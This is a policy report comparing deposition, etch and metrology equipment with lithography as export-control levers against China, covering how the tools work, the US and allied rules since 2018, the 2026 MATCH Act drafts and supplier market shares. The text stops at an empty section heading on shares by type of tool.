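# Deposition, etch and metrology equipment as an export-control lever compared with lithography

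## The tools, the controls and what makes a chokepoint

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment turns blank silicon discs, called wafers, into computer chips. Firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make nearly all the advanced machines, and their governments restrict sales to China, chiefly to slow its production of chips for artificial intelligence and modern weapons. The best-known restriction is on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of scanners that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. But a chip factory, or fab, also needs machines that deposit films, etch them away and measure the result, and governments control many of those too. Whether these other machines give as much leverage as EUV depends partly on engineering and partly on law and diplomacy.

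Equipment makes up 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Individual machines start at $5–10 million, and an EUV scanner costs nearly $400 million.

### Once round the production loop

A fab builds a chip in layers, often dozens of them, and puts the wafer through much the same sequence of machines for each one. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) traces a single layer from start to finish. The first step is deposition, in which a machine covers the wafer with a thin film that will become part of the chip. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react to form a solid film. Fabs use this method for most insulators, for silicon and for some metals. Sputtering, the usual method for metals, knocks atoms off a solid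 block and onto the wafer. Atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips require, builds the film one layer of atoms at a time.

In the next step, lithography, a machine called a track spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the new film. The scanner then uses light to project a reduced image of the circuit pattern onto the coating from a plate called a mask. In the common type of resist, light makes the exposed parts soluble. The track washes them off, leaving a temporary stencil on the film, which is not yet patterned.

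Etching makes the pattern permanent by removing the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. Advanced fabs mostly etch with plasma, an electrically charged gas, because plasma can cut straight down. Liquid chemicals tend to eat sideways as well, so fabs now use them largely for cleaning. Conductors and insulators need different etchers. The most delicate machines, atomic layer etchers, shape the smallest features of chips below the 10-nanometre node. (A nanometre, or nm, is a billionth of a metre; a node is a generation of manufacturing, and its name no longer matches any one length on the chip.)

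After the etch, the fab strips the resist and cleans the wafer. For some layers, it also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts, or heats the wafer to alter its properties. A polishing machine then flattens the surface before the fab deposits the next film.

Metrology and inspection tools, together known as process control, examine the wafer without changing it. Metrology tools take measurements to keep each process within its narrow limits, and inspection tools look for defects. Fuller (2023) explains in *Tech War or Phony War?* that both directly affect yield, the share of chips that work. IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* estimates that the full process takes two to four months. A fab that found its faults only at the end would already have spoiled months of wafers.

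Chipmaking takes hundreds to thousands of steps, depending on what is counted as one step. *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, by the component maker MKS, stresses that each step must go almost perfectly. If a process has 500 steps and each one spares 99.9% of the chips, about 61% survive (0.999 to the power of 500). At 99.99% per step, about 95% survive. A fab that has to use slightly worse machines at many steps may therefore still make advanced chips, but with fewer good ones per wafer and at a higher price. If it has no machine at all for a necessary step, it can't make any, even if the missing machine is a cheap one.

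### Finer lines without finer light

The wavelength of the light limits how closely a scanner can print. Engineers measure closeness as pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next, and for a single exposure the theoretical minimum is

smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture),

where numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the most advanced kind after EUV, use light of 193 nm and put a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. That gives a floor of about 71 nm, and about 76 nm in practice. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an EUV scanner can print much finer lines in one pass.

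Fabs use multi-patterning to make lines closer together than the scanner can print unaided. In its simpler form, the fab prints and etches half of the lines, then prints and etches the other half in the gaps, but the two halves may not line up. The self-aligned form avoids that risk by using deposition and etching to position the extra lines. The fab prints a set of temporary lines, deposits an even film over them, and etches the film back until it remains only on the sides of each line. It then removes the temporary lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one, at half the original pitch. Repeating the process produces four walls for each original line. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, a technical newsletter article by chentfred, puts the limit of this quadruple patterning at 19 nm, a quarter of what the scanner can print unaided.

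The thickness of the deposited film, rather than the light, now sets the width of those walls, so any unevenness in the film becomes unevenness in the circuit. This is why Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV* calls sophisticated atomic layer deposition the key to the technique. The technique is also laborious. Applied Materials' *Materials enabled patterning helps eliminate trade offs in PPAC* gives 15 steps for conventional quadruple patterning and 11 for the company's own version. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, has an interest in advertising the saving, but even 11 steps is a lot of work for one set of lines. Self-aligned patterning also constrains the designer, because it suits long parallel lines and produces features in pairs, whereas repeated printing and etching allows freer shapes. chentfred's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* describes a patent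 application in which SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, combines the two methods.

A fab without EUV needs more deposition, etching and measurement to process the same wafer. Khan and colleagues likewise note that EUV scanners simplify the non-lithography steps and reduce the need for them. This complicates any comparison between lithography and the other tools. Part of the leverage from controlling etch and deposition tools exists only because China lacks EUV, and the EUV ban would be weaker if Chinese fabs could buy every other tool they needed to work around it.

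### Three kinds of chip

How much each tool matters depends on the type of chip. Logic chips, such as processors, gain the most from EUV because their dense, irregular wiring is hard to make with multi-patterning. DRAM, a computer's working memory, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. Its cells sit in regular rows that suit self-aligned patterning, and its tall, narrow capacitors require deep etching and very even films.

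3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, depends least on fine printing. Its makers add capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells, which they do by depositing alternating films and etching narrow holes down through them. In ASML's own guide to chipmaking, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, Li (2023) noted designs of up to 175 layers and wrote that etching was becoming more important and more difficult as the stacks grew. Fuller estimates that the market for etching technology doubled as logic moved from the 16/14 nm node to 5 nm and NAND from 64 layers to 192. An etch control therefore threatens a NAND maker far more than an EUV control does. American rules reflect the differences between chip types, setting thresholds by node for logic, by cell spacing for DRAM and by number of layers for NAND.

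### How a control reaches an etch tool

Most of these controls are licence requirements, so their effect depends on how often officials approve applications. Fuller argues that in the year after October 2022 the United States granted licences so freely that SMIC was later able to make an advanced phone chip for Huawei. The law can require a licence in several ways, and a single plasma etcher bound for a Chinese fab can illustrate all of them.

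If the etcher's specifications match an entry on the American control list for advanced tools, a countrywide control applies, and the seller needs a licence to send it to any buyer in China. If it is an older model below that threshold, an end-user control still applies when the buyer is on the Entity List, the American register of organisations to which exporters may not send goods without a licence. The end-user control is weaker when listed buyers can hide their identity. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), promoting a bill to tighten the rules, complained that Beijing easily gets round such restrictions with front companies, and IAPS describes Huawei using networks of affiliates in this way.

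Even if the buyer of the same older etcher is on no list, an end-use control can apply because of what the plant makes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out this control in *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025). The seller needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knows that the plant makes advanced chips. If the seller cannot tell what the plant makes, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment on the control list. Packaging lines are generally exempt. The regulation also covers listed goods that help a Chinese company build its own chipmaking tools, such as a power generator for a Chinese-made etcher.

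Limits on US persons apply to people and companies rather than goods. An etcher built abroad without American technology might fall outside every rule described so far, but an American engineer may still need a licence to help install it in an advanced Chinese fab.

Finally, the foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to some goods made in other countries with American technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened it to equipment containing essential components, such as chips, that could not have been made without American technology. Almost all modern etchers need chips to run. In BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), one version of the rule covers specified advanced tools going anywhere in China, and another covers a broader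 range of tools, but only where certain marked companies on the Entity List are involved. IAPS gives a Japanese toolmaker as its example of a firm that would need an American licence, but TIMEWELL's *FDPR foreign direct product rule expansion* (2026), a consultancy's guide, states that both equipment rules exempt shipments from Japan. If so, an etcher shipped from Japan may need only a Japanese licence, even if it would need an American one when shipped from a third country.

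A countrywide control is the simplest to enforce because a customs officer only has to recognise the machine, but it also stops sales to factories that make ordinary chips. End-user and end-use controls allow those sales, but the seller has to find out who its customer really is.

### Four tests of a chokepoint

Politicians and analysts use "chokepoint" loosely. Khan and colleagues apply it to items that advanced chipmaking requires and that only the United States and its allies produce. Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets a stricter definition. The amendment is a version of the MATCH Act, the pending bill to align allied equipment controls with American ones, and it counts a tool as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes it "in high volume" with comparable capabilities. A Chinese laboratory prototype would therefore not disqualify a tool. Both definitions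 describe who makes what today, which is not enough for a government to judge how much pressure it can apply, and for how long. For that purpose, a chokepoint is a product that the buyer needs, cannot soon replace, and can get only from suppliers willing to act together. This definition leads to four tests.

**Number of suppliers.** Suppliers have to be counted separately for each type of machine, because many companies sell deposition equipment but only one or two may sell the machine that deposits a given film at a given size. Fuller reports that when critics doubted that the United States could act alone, the Commerce Department replied that American firms monopolised eleven pieces of equipment that advanced fabs could not run without.

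A chokepoint's strength depends partly on how long a substitute would take to develop. A working prototype isn't enough, because a fab needs a machine that runs all day at high yield. The substitute may also be a different process, such as multi-patterning, which is a costly alternative to EUV.

**Whether machines already sold still depend on the seller.** Tools need parts, calibration and software, and a supplier that withdraws these can hurt a fab years after delivery. American firms may not service tools in China's advanced fabs, whereas ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

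**Whether all supplier governments act together.** If one government forbids a sale and another permits it, a rival firm can take the order, which is known as backfilling. The American end-use rule allows for this. BIS presumes that it will refuse most Chinese applications, but it decides case by case where a foreign machine outside the rule does the same job. Even allies find it hard to stay united. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act on 30 November 2026. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, offered closer coordination but said that allies must agree on controls, not impose them on one another.

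EUV does very well on three of the four tests. ASML is the only supplier, and by IAPS's figures it spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing the technology to market, though a follower who knows that the machine can work may need less. The Dutch government blocked sales to China in 2019 at American urging, and because no other country produced the machines, no other government could permit a replacement sale. The remaining test, dependence on the seller after delivery, hardly applies because ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to China. There is no machine there to deny parts to, or for Chinese engineers to keep running or take apart.

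## Official rules and bills: what was controlled, when and why

US controls on other chipmaking equipment came before the restriction on EUV scanners, which is usually treated as the starting point. In 2018, the year before the Dutch refused to let EUV scanners go to China, the US Commerce Department put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) describes Jinhua as the first Chinese chipmaker to face restrictions on buying American equipment. No American company makes the scanners that modern fabs use, so the listing worked through etch, deposition and inspection tools, and Jinhua nearly went out of business. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped develop export controls at the White House and the State Department, so he knows the subject well but is partly judging his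 own work.

Commerce justified the listing by arguing that Jinhua's planned DRAM output, probably based on American technology, threatened the American companies that supply memory for military systems. This reason had little to do with artificial intelligence.

Jinhua's listing was an end-user control on a single company, whereas the refusal of EUV exports in 2019 kept a type of machine from every buyer in China. The United States returned to listing companies in December 2020, when it added SMIC. It applied a presumption of denial to licences for equipment needed only at 10 nm and below, and reviewed other applications case by case.

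China as a whole lost access to EUV scanners first, and to some deposition tools next. In October 2022, BIS added entry 3B090 to the American control list, covering deposition tools essential to advanced chips. Immersion DUV scanners, the best remaining lithography machines, faced no comparable countrywide control until Japan and the Netherlands acted in 2023.

### What each rule caught

The entries in 3B090 were specific. One covered chemical vapour deposition machines that fill a hole with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up and leave no gap larger than 3 nm in the metal. Most American etch and metrology tools did not match any entry, so the end-use control on advanced fabs restricted them instead.

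Forty-three commenters responded to the equipment controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) answered them when it revised the rule in October 2023. Their technical complaints show how hard it is to specify which deposition tools a rule should cover. One commenter pointed out that the rule covered machines that deposit cobalt with an electric current (electroplating) but not machines that do the same job chemically. BIS agreed and extended the rule to cover both. Another said the word "tungsten" looked like a mistake, because fabs had been depositing tungsten by chemical vapour for more than two decades, on chips at the 90 nm node and larger. BIS rewrote that entry to describe the tungsten process more exactly.

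An EUV scanner is easy to define by the wavelength of its light. A deposition tool for a 7 nm chip and one for a 90 nm chip may use the same metal and basic chemistry, so officials have to define the controlled machine by the quality of the film it can make. If they define it badly, they either allow exports of tools that can make advanced chips or block exports of harmless ones.

The October 2023 rule also moved the entries into two older categories, 3B001 for manufacturing equipment and 3B002 for testing and inspection equipment, because BIS thought familiar numbers would make compliance easier around the world. It added more types of tool, including etchers that can remove silicon-germanium while leaving silicon almost untouched, which is a step in building the newest transistors. Licence requirements now covered mainland China, Macau and other destinations under American arms embargoes.

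For lithography, the same rule relied on American parts inside foreign machines. American export law normally doesn't cover a foreign product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value. BIS cut that allowance to zero for one class of immersion scanner, so a single controlled American part could bring a Dutch scanner under American rules. Etchers and deposition tools exported from the United States needed no such provision because they were already under American law.

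Japan and the Netherlands had by then introduced their own rules. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 items. Eleven related to deposition, four to lithography, three to etching, three to cleaning, and one each to heat treatment and inspection. The Dutch rule of September 2023 is best known for covering immersion scanners, but it also required licences for some atomic layer deposition machines and some epitaxy machines, which grow crystalline films. In April 2025 the Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection equipment.

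The largest American expansion of equipment controls came in December 2024 and covered 24 types of tool, including etch, deposition, lithography, ion implantation, annealing, metrology, inspection and cleaning equipment. Two new categories, 3B993 and 3B994, cover machines that can make either advanced or ordinary chips, including the DUV scanners that the stricter countrywide controls had left out. According to McGuire, the Commerce Department had identified these machines as chokepoints for China but controlled them only for certain Chinese fabs, so other Chinese fabs could still buy them.

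On the same day, BIS added fabs and Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List, listing the toolmakers to impair their ability to build equipment. American policy now targeted China's ability to replace foreign tools as well as to use them. This was a significant change for etch and deposition, where Chinese companies already sold working machines.

### Why the controls widened

Analysts usually offer engineering or political explanations for why export controls spread beyond lithography. The engineering explanations are that Chinese fabs can make advanced chips without EUV and that memory depends less on fine printing. The political explanations are that the United States has direct legal power over its own toolmakers and that it had to stop foreign rivals from taking the sales those toolmakers lost. The reasons BIS gave in the preambles to its rules support some of these explanations more than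 others.

In October 2023, BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's military modernisation and its ability to violate human rights. It stressed the value of advanced chips for weapons design, surveillance and artificial intelligence, and compared its method to a scalpel. By December 2024, it had added that China was responding to the earlier controls by supporting research, building extra plants as alternative suppliers and funding domestic toolmakers. BIS also conceded that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

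The background section of the 2024 rule mentions neither EUV nor multi-patterning. The engineering explanation may still be right, but outsiders supplied it, and BIS did not base its case on it.

The official reasons cite memory for its uses. The 2023 preamble refers to weapons systems that need memory for large amounts of data, and the 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. BIS did not argue in either document that memory makers could manage without advanced scanners. Still, the first company to lose American tools was a DRAM maker, and etch and deposition controls were the obvious way for Washington to put pressure on such a firm.

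BIS's replies to commenters support the jurisdictional explanation more directly. Many commenters complained that the October 2022 controls were unilateral, and pointed out that Congress had stated a preference for controls agreed with other countries. They warned that foreign machines would undercut the American rule and that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. BIS replied that the threat was urgent enough to justify acting while it sought wider agreement. It could act alone more easily on a deposition tool made in California than on a scanner made in the Netherlands. The timing also fits, since the American measures of 2018, 2020 and 2022 all came before the broad Japanese and Dutch rules.

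Backfilling explains the later steps better than the early ones. BIS acted in October 2022 without matching allied rules in place. McGuire calls the subsequent agreements with Japan and the Netherlands critically important, because without them or some other way of controlling foreign tools, allied firms could have taken much of the forbidden business. He says the Biden administration extended the foreign direct product rule in December 2024 because it had learned that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms were supplying listed Chinese fabs with equipment that their parent companies could not sell them.

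The history of the controls is weak evidence of how replaceable each tool is, because a government may well control the machines it can easily restrict before those that matter more. The US government began with etch and deposition tools partly because American companies made them.

### Where the allied rules stop short

One commenter observed in 2023 that no ally had imposed similar limits on its own nationals' support for advanced chipmaking in China. The difference remained in November 2025, when McGuire's testimony provided the fullest comparison of the two systems.

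| What the control covers | United States | Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Specified advanced tools, anywhere in China | Licence required | Broadly the same tools |
| Other tools for advanced Chinese fabs | All American tools | Only certain advanced tools |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Off limits to US persons | Largely unrestricted |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Most major toolmakers on the Entity List | No restriction, except on parts specially designed for tools under countrywide control |

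The main gap in the countrywide controls is in lithography, because some DUV scanners, which only Dutch and Japanese companies make, may still go to China. In the controls on individual fabs, the gap is wider for etch, deposition and metrology equipment than for lithography. An American company cannot sell even an old etcher to an advanced Chinese fab, but McGuire's account implies that a Japanese company often can.

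McGuire argues that this difference has moved business from American to allied suppliers. He cites a congressional investigation that found ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese companies off limits to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their overall revenue from China grew by half. Because the figure combines scanners and etchers, it does not show how much of the business American firms lost went to these two suppliers. No American company would have sold those customers an immersion scanner. Tokyo Electron's etch and deposition machines are a closer match for what American companies had to stop selling.

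The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 could have closed most of this gap. McGuire describes it as nearly impossible to design around, because a toolmaker would have to remove American technology from the whole chip supply chain. But the rule exempts products from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies matter most. The Biden administration exempted them while urging their governments to tighten their own controls.

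McGuire proposed suspending the exemptions and restoring them only to countries that fully match the American controls, as the United States did when it organised controls on Russia in 2022. He also wanted to control 3B993 and 3B994 tools throughout China, along with any tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size all advanced fabs use. The wafer-size rule would have been simple to enforce, but it would have affected many ordinary factories, because 300 mm tools are common in fabs at 90 nm and below.

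### Subsidiaries, affiliates and Hua Hong

Listed companies can easily buy through affiliates, which weakens the controls on every type of tool. In an appendix, McGuire lists Chinese firms that he thinks should be on the Entity List but are not. He describes Huawei-affiliated fabs across the street from listed ones, and new SMIC sites that the company presents as 28 nm plants although evidence suggests more advanced work. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, was not on the Entity List, although limits on US persons applied to it.

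BIS tried to deal with the problem in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which would have automatically extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved that date to 10 January 2027 without giving a policy reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the delay to the US-China trade truce. For now, exporters must still check each subsidiary separately, and an unlisted subsidiary can receive an older etcher or deposition tool unless another control applies.

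The Commerce Department can restrict sales to a particular customer more quickly by writing to its suppliers. Such a letter can require a company to get a licence for certain goods or buyers without a new published rule. In April 2026 the department sent letters about Hua Hong, a large Chinese contract chipmaker known mainly for mature chips. McGuire had already warned that Huali, a company in the Hua Hong group, was developing a 7 nm process. Letters are suitable when a maker of mature chips seems to be moving towards advanced ones. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a Japanese toolmaker that does not need an American licence can still sell unless Japan takes similar action.

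### The MATCH Act and the cryogenic etch tools

On 2 April 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act to try to settle the disagreement with the allies by law. The bill would give American officials a fixed period to persuade allied governments to match American controls. If they failed, the United States would have to impose controls on the allied companies' products itself.

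The first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), went well beyond matching existing rules. It would have placed a countrywide control on all immersion DUV scanners, whatever their performance, and on three groups of non-lithography tools: cryogenic etch equipment, which etches at very low temperatures and is useful for the deep holes in 3D NAND; deposition and etch equipment for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked chips; and equipment for depositing cobalt. The bill prescribed a policy of denial for all of these, with an exception for existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run.

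Equipment makers in the United States and abroad were alarmed. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters on 16 April, quoted an expert who called the bill a "runaway train". American toolmakers had long complained that they faced stricter rules than their foreign rivals. The bill would help them by raising the rivals' restrictions to the American level, but it would also add restrictions that would cost American companies sales. Micron, the American memory maker, supported the bill and had a commercial interest in it, since CXMT and YMTC are its competitors.

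Two weeks after introducing the bill, Baumgartner had prepared a shorter version. Freifeld reported that it dropped the countrywide curbs on cryogenic etch tools, which Lam Research makes in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan, but kept the new ban on immersion scanners. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April, also no longer names through-silicon-via or cobalt tools.

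Because of existing rules, part of this retreat had little practical effect. The revised bill still covers everything in category 3B001, which has included specified cobalt deposition equipment since October 2023. The most obvious Chinese customer for a cryogenic etcher is YMTC, the country's main NAND maker. American companies already could not supply its advanced fabs, and the revised bill would still stop foreign companies from selling to the YMTC, CXMT and SMIC facilities that Washington has closed to American tools. That ban would cover a Tokyo Electron cryogenic etcher whether or not the bill named it. Officials could also add the tool to the countrywide list later if they decided it met the bill's general test.

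But the revision did leave cryogenic etchers available to Chinese buyers outside the restricted facilities, such as a new memory company or an affiliate that officials had not yet identified. Less noticeably, it also shortened the bill's minimum list. The first draft had presumed that every tool in 3B993 would come under countrywide control unless officials decided otherwise. The revised text kept only 3B993.f.1, the entry for scanners, and dropped the category's other dual-purpose tools, which McGuire had wanted to control throughout China.

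The revised text includes no reason for dropping the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching while keeping the one on immersion scanners. Members of Congress may have believed that scanners were the stronger chokepoint because China could replace an etch tool more easily. An equally plausible explanation is that they wanted to protect American exporters. The etching ban would have cost an American company sales, while the scanner ban falls on ASML and its Japanese competitors.

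### How the June text defines a "key chokepoint"

Baumgartner offered another version as an amendment on 16 June 2026. It directs Commerce and State Department officials, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments, to identify "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days of enactment and to repeat the review each year for five years. A tool qualifies if American export law could reach it and no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other country under an American arms embargo that the Secretary of State designates.

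The jurisdictional condition excludes very few foreign machines. A machine meets this condition if it contains any controlled American content, or if it contains chips presumably designed or made with American technology. Most disputes would therefore be about what counts as "comparable" and "high volume", and the amendment lets officials decide how to determine both.

Some equipment counts as a key chokepoint whatever the review finds. This minimum list covers all equipment and components in 3B001 and 3B002, as those categories stood on 1 January 2026, and equipment that meets the description in 3B993.f.1. Baumgartner removes one of the technical conditions in 3B993.f.1, so that more scanners are covered. The list includes many etch, deposition and inspection tools, but only those that the American rules already single out as advanced. For immersion scanners alone, it extends to less advanced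 machines that the United States had controlled only for particular fabs.

The legal label "key chokepoint" is poor evidence of leverage, because it would apply to any etcher in 3B001 even if a Chinese company were already producing a good copy in quantity. The annual review could add tools to the minimum list but not remove them.

Officials would also have to consider whether the components named in the amendment are chokepoints. These are electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers, some radio-frequency power generators and impedance matching networks. An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer in place with electric charge. The generator supplies the power that turns gas into plasma, and the matching network makes sure the power goes into the plasma instead of reflecting back. These three are typical parts of etchers and plasma deposition tools. If officials decided that a named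 component was not a chokepoint, they would have to explain their method and certify that the government had no information to the contrary.

The interest in components follows from another part of the amendment, which treats the facilities of every Chinese equipment maker as "key" facilities, alongside fabs that make advanced chips. Allied governments would have to restrict all relevant goods going to these facilities, including ordinary components, or the United States would do so for them. A Chinese company that can build an etcher could still lose access to the imported generator or chuck inside it. Countrywide controls on finished tools would not cut off these parts. Losing them matters more for etch and deposition, where Chinese makers have products to sell, than for advanced scanners.

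The amendment gives officials several ways to control a Japanese or Dutch machine if the allied government does not act. They could withdraw the exemptions from the foreign direct product rule, or forbid the use of American components in tools bound for China. They could also rely on General Prohibition 10, which already bars people from dealing in goods when they know of an export violation. McGuire had proposed using the same rule to control servicing. He argued that an advanced Chinese fab has probably acquired some of its equipment unlawfully, so anyone who maintains that equipment needs permission.

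Under the amendment, servicing any relevant item in a key facility would require a licence. Servicing includes repairs, remote work, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. The first draft had called for officials to refuse these licences. Freifeld reported that the revision removed the policy of denial, and the operative clauses of the June text require only a licence. A reporting clause is less clear, because it requires officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the clause before it sets a presumption of denial for exports. A court or a future administration could read the two together and conclude that officials should usually refuse servicing applications too.

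### The House and Senate versions

Senator Pete Ricketts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April, between the two April House versions. It is close to the stricter House draft, but its chokepoint test is more detailed.

| | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese output that would defeat the general test | High volume, comparable with the market leader's product | Enough for 75% of demand in countries of concern, comparable with the market leader's product | High volume, comparable with American and allied products |
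| Non-lithography tools named in words | Cryogenic etch, through-silicon-via etch and deposition, cobalt deposition | The same | None; 3B001 and 3B002 by number |
| Immersion DUV scanners | All | All | Those in 3B993.f.1, with one condition removed |
| Servicing at restricted facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Time for allied governments to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
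| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

Under the Senate's test, a tool is very likely to count. For a type of etcher not to count, Chinese toolmakers would have to be able to supply 75 of every 100 that chipmakers in the countries of concern want each year. An advanced chipmaker outside those countries, choosing freely for high-volume production, would also have to consider the Chinese machine at least as good as the market leader's, taking cost, speed, reliability and precision into account.

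The Senate's definition identifies tools in which foreign companies have an advantage, a much larger group than the tools a Chinese fab could not run without. Few new suppliers in any industry would pass a comparison with established companies, but a Chinese fab that has lost access to Lam's machine needs only a replacement that works well enough. The definition also appears to fix the comparison at the date of enactment, so later Chinese progress might not count.

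The two chambers also differ over how to treat allies. The Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, as the best and most sustainable route. Before the United States extends its controls to an allied country's products, officials must certify that diplomacy with that country has failed and that further delay would harm national security. The House versions require officials either to certify that every allied supplier country has complied or to send Congress a list of those that have not. The June text adds some protection for American toolmakers by barring officials from reading it as an instruction to impose controls on American companies alone while allied rules remain weaker in practice.

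### The defence bill

In the summer, supporters began trying to attach the export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported on a move to add three measures aimed at China (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts.

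On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed for three export-control bills, and that the text of the defence package could appear within days. The main bill of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, concerns sales of finished AI chips, not the machines that make them.

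The MATCH Act's fate was less certain. In a Taiwanese report of 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 葉 (2026) wrote that members of Congress were still trying to add it to the defence bill before the holiday recess. The Dutch government had called the bill an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. A senior European official said the White House had answered the EU's complaints by describing the bill as Congress's own initiative.

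The Senate version would give allied governments 150 days to comply, while the June House text would allow them 240. The two versions also differ in how they treat specific tools, which matters even more to makers of etch and deposition equipment. The Senate version would put cryogenic etchers under countrywide control by name, while the House version would let officials decide whether to control any that 3B001 does not already cover.

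## Market-share data: who supplies each kind of tool

Both chambers' versions of the MATCH Act would require officials to judge how much equipment China makes for itself. Two published market-share figures for 2025 differ mostly because one measures Chinese companies' share of worldwide sales and the other measures their share of equipment inside China. Chinese companies earned 10.2% of worldwide revenue from etching and cleaning machines, according to Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*. Van Gerven (2026), in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, cites the China Semiconductor Industry Association for a domestic share of more than 40% in etching and deposition equipment.

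Five companies lead the industry. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with revenue of $27.5 billion, ahead of Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, which makes inspection tools. ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and the other three are American.

### How the Explorer counts

The most detailed public figures come from the Supply Chain Explorer, an online database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's July 2025 analysis, toolmakers report their revenue to the research firm TechInsights, which supplements their responses with public information and modelling. CSET calculates market shares from these revenue figures. TechInsights also questions buyers and tries to check each number from at least three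 directions, according to its *Semiconductor Market Research Methodology*. The results are still estimates, but they are better founded than most.

ETO's *Documentation* assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Lam Research's sales therefore count as American, even though its largest factory is in Malaysia (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*). Mattson Technology is based in the United States, but its sales count as Chinese because the Chinese company Beijing E-Town bought it in 2016. The rule can mislead about which country has legal power over a machine, since American officials can stop a Mattson machine from leaving the United States whoever owns the company.

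ACM Research, which makes cleaning equipment, is even harder to assign to a country. It is listed in the United States but does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai. Its sales were $901 million in 2025, and the cleaning category is small enough that counting them as American or Chinese noticeably changes each country's share.

CSET's data do not record where each sale took place, so world market shares do not indicate who bought the machines. The data also exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. If Huawei's affiliates were making etchers solely for Huawei's fabs, the data would understate China's share.

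CSET itself calls market share a lagging indicator and warns against using it to judge a company's specific capabilities. A new etcher may spend a long time on trial in a fab before it brings in much revenue. Revenue also combines sales of old and advanced tools. A million dollars spent on an etcher for 90 nm chips raises a company's share as much as a million spent on one for 5 nm chips, although only the second would help a Chinese fab make an AI processor.

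### Shares by type of tool

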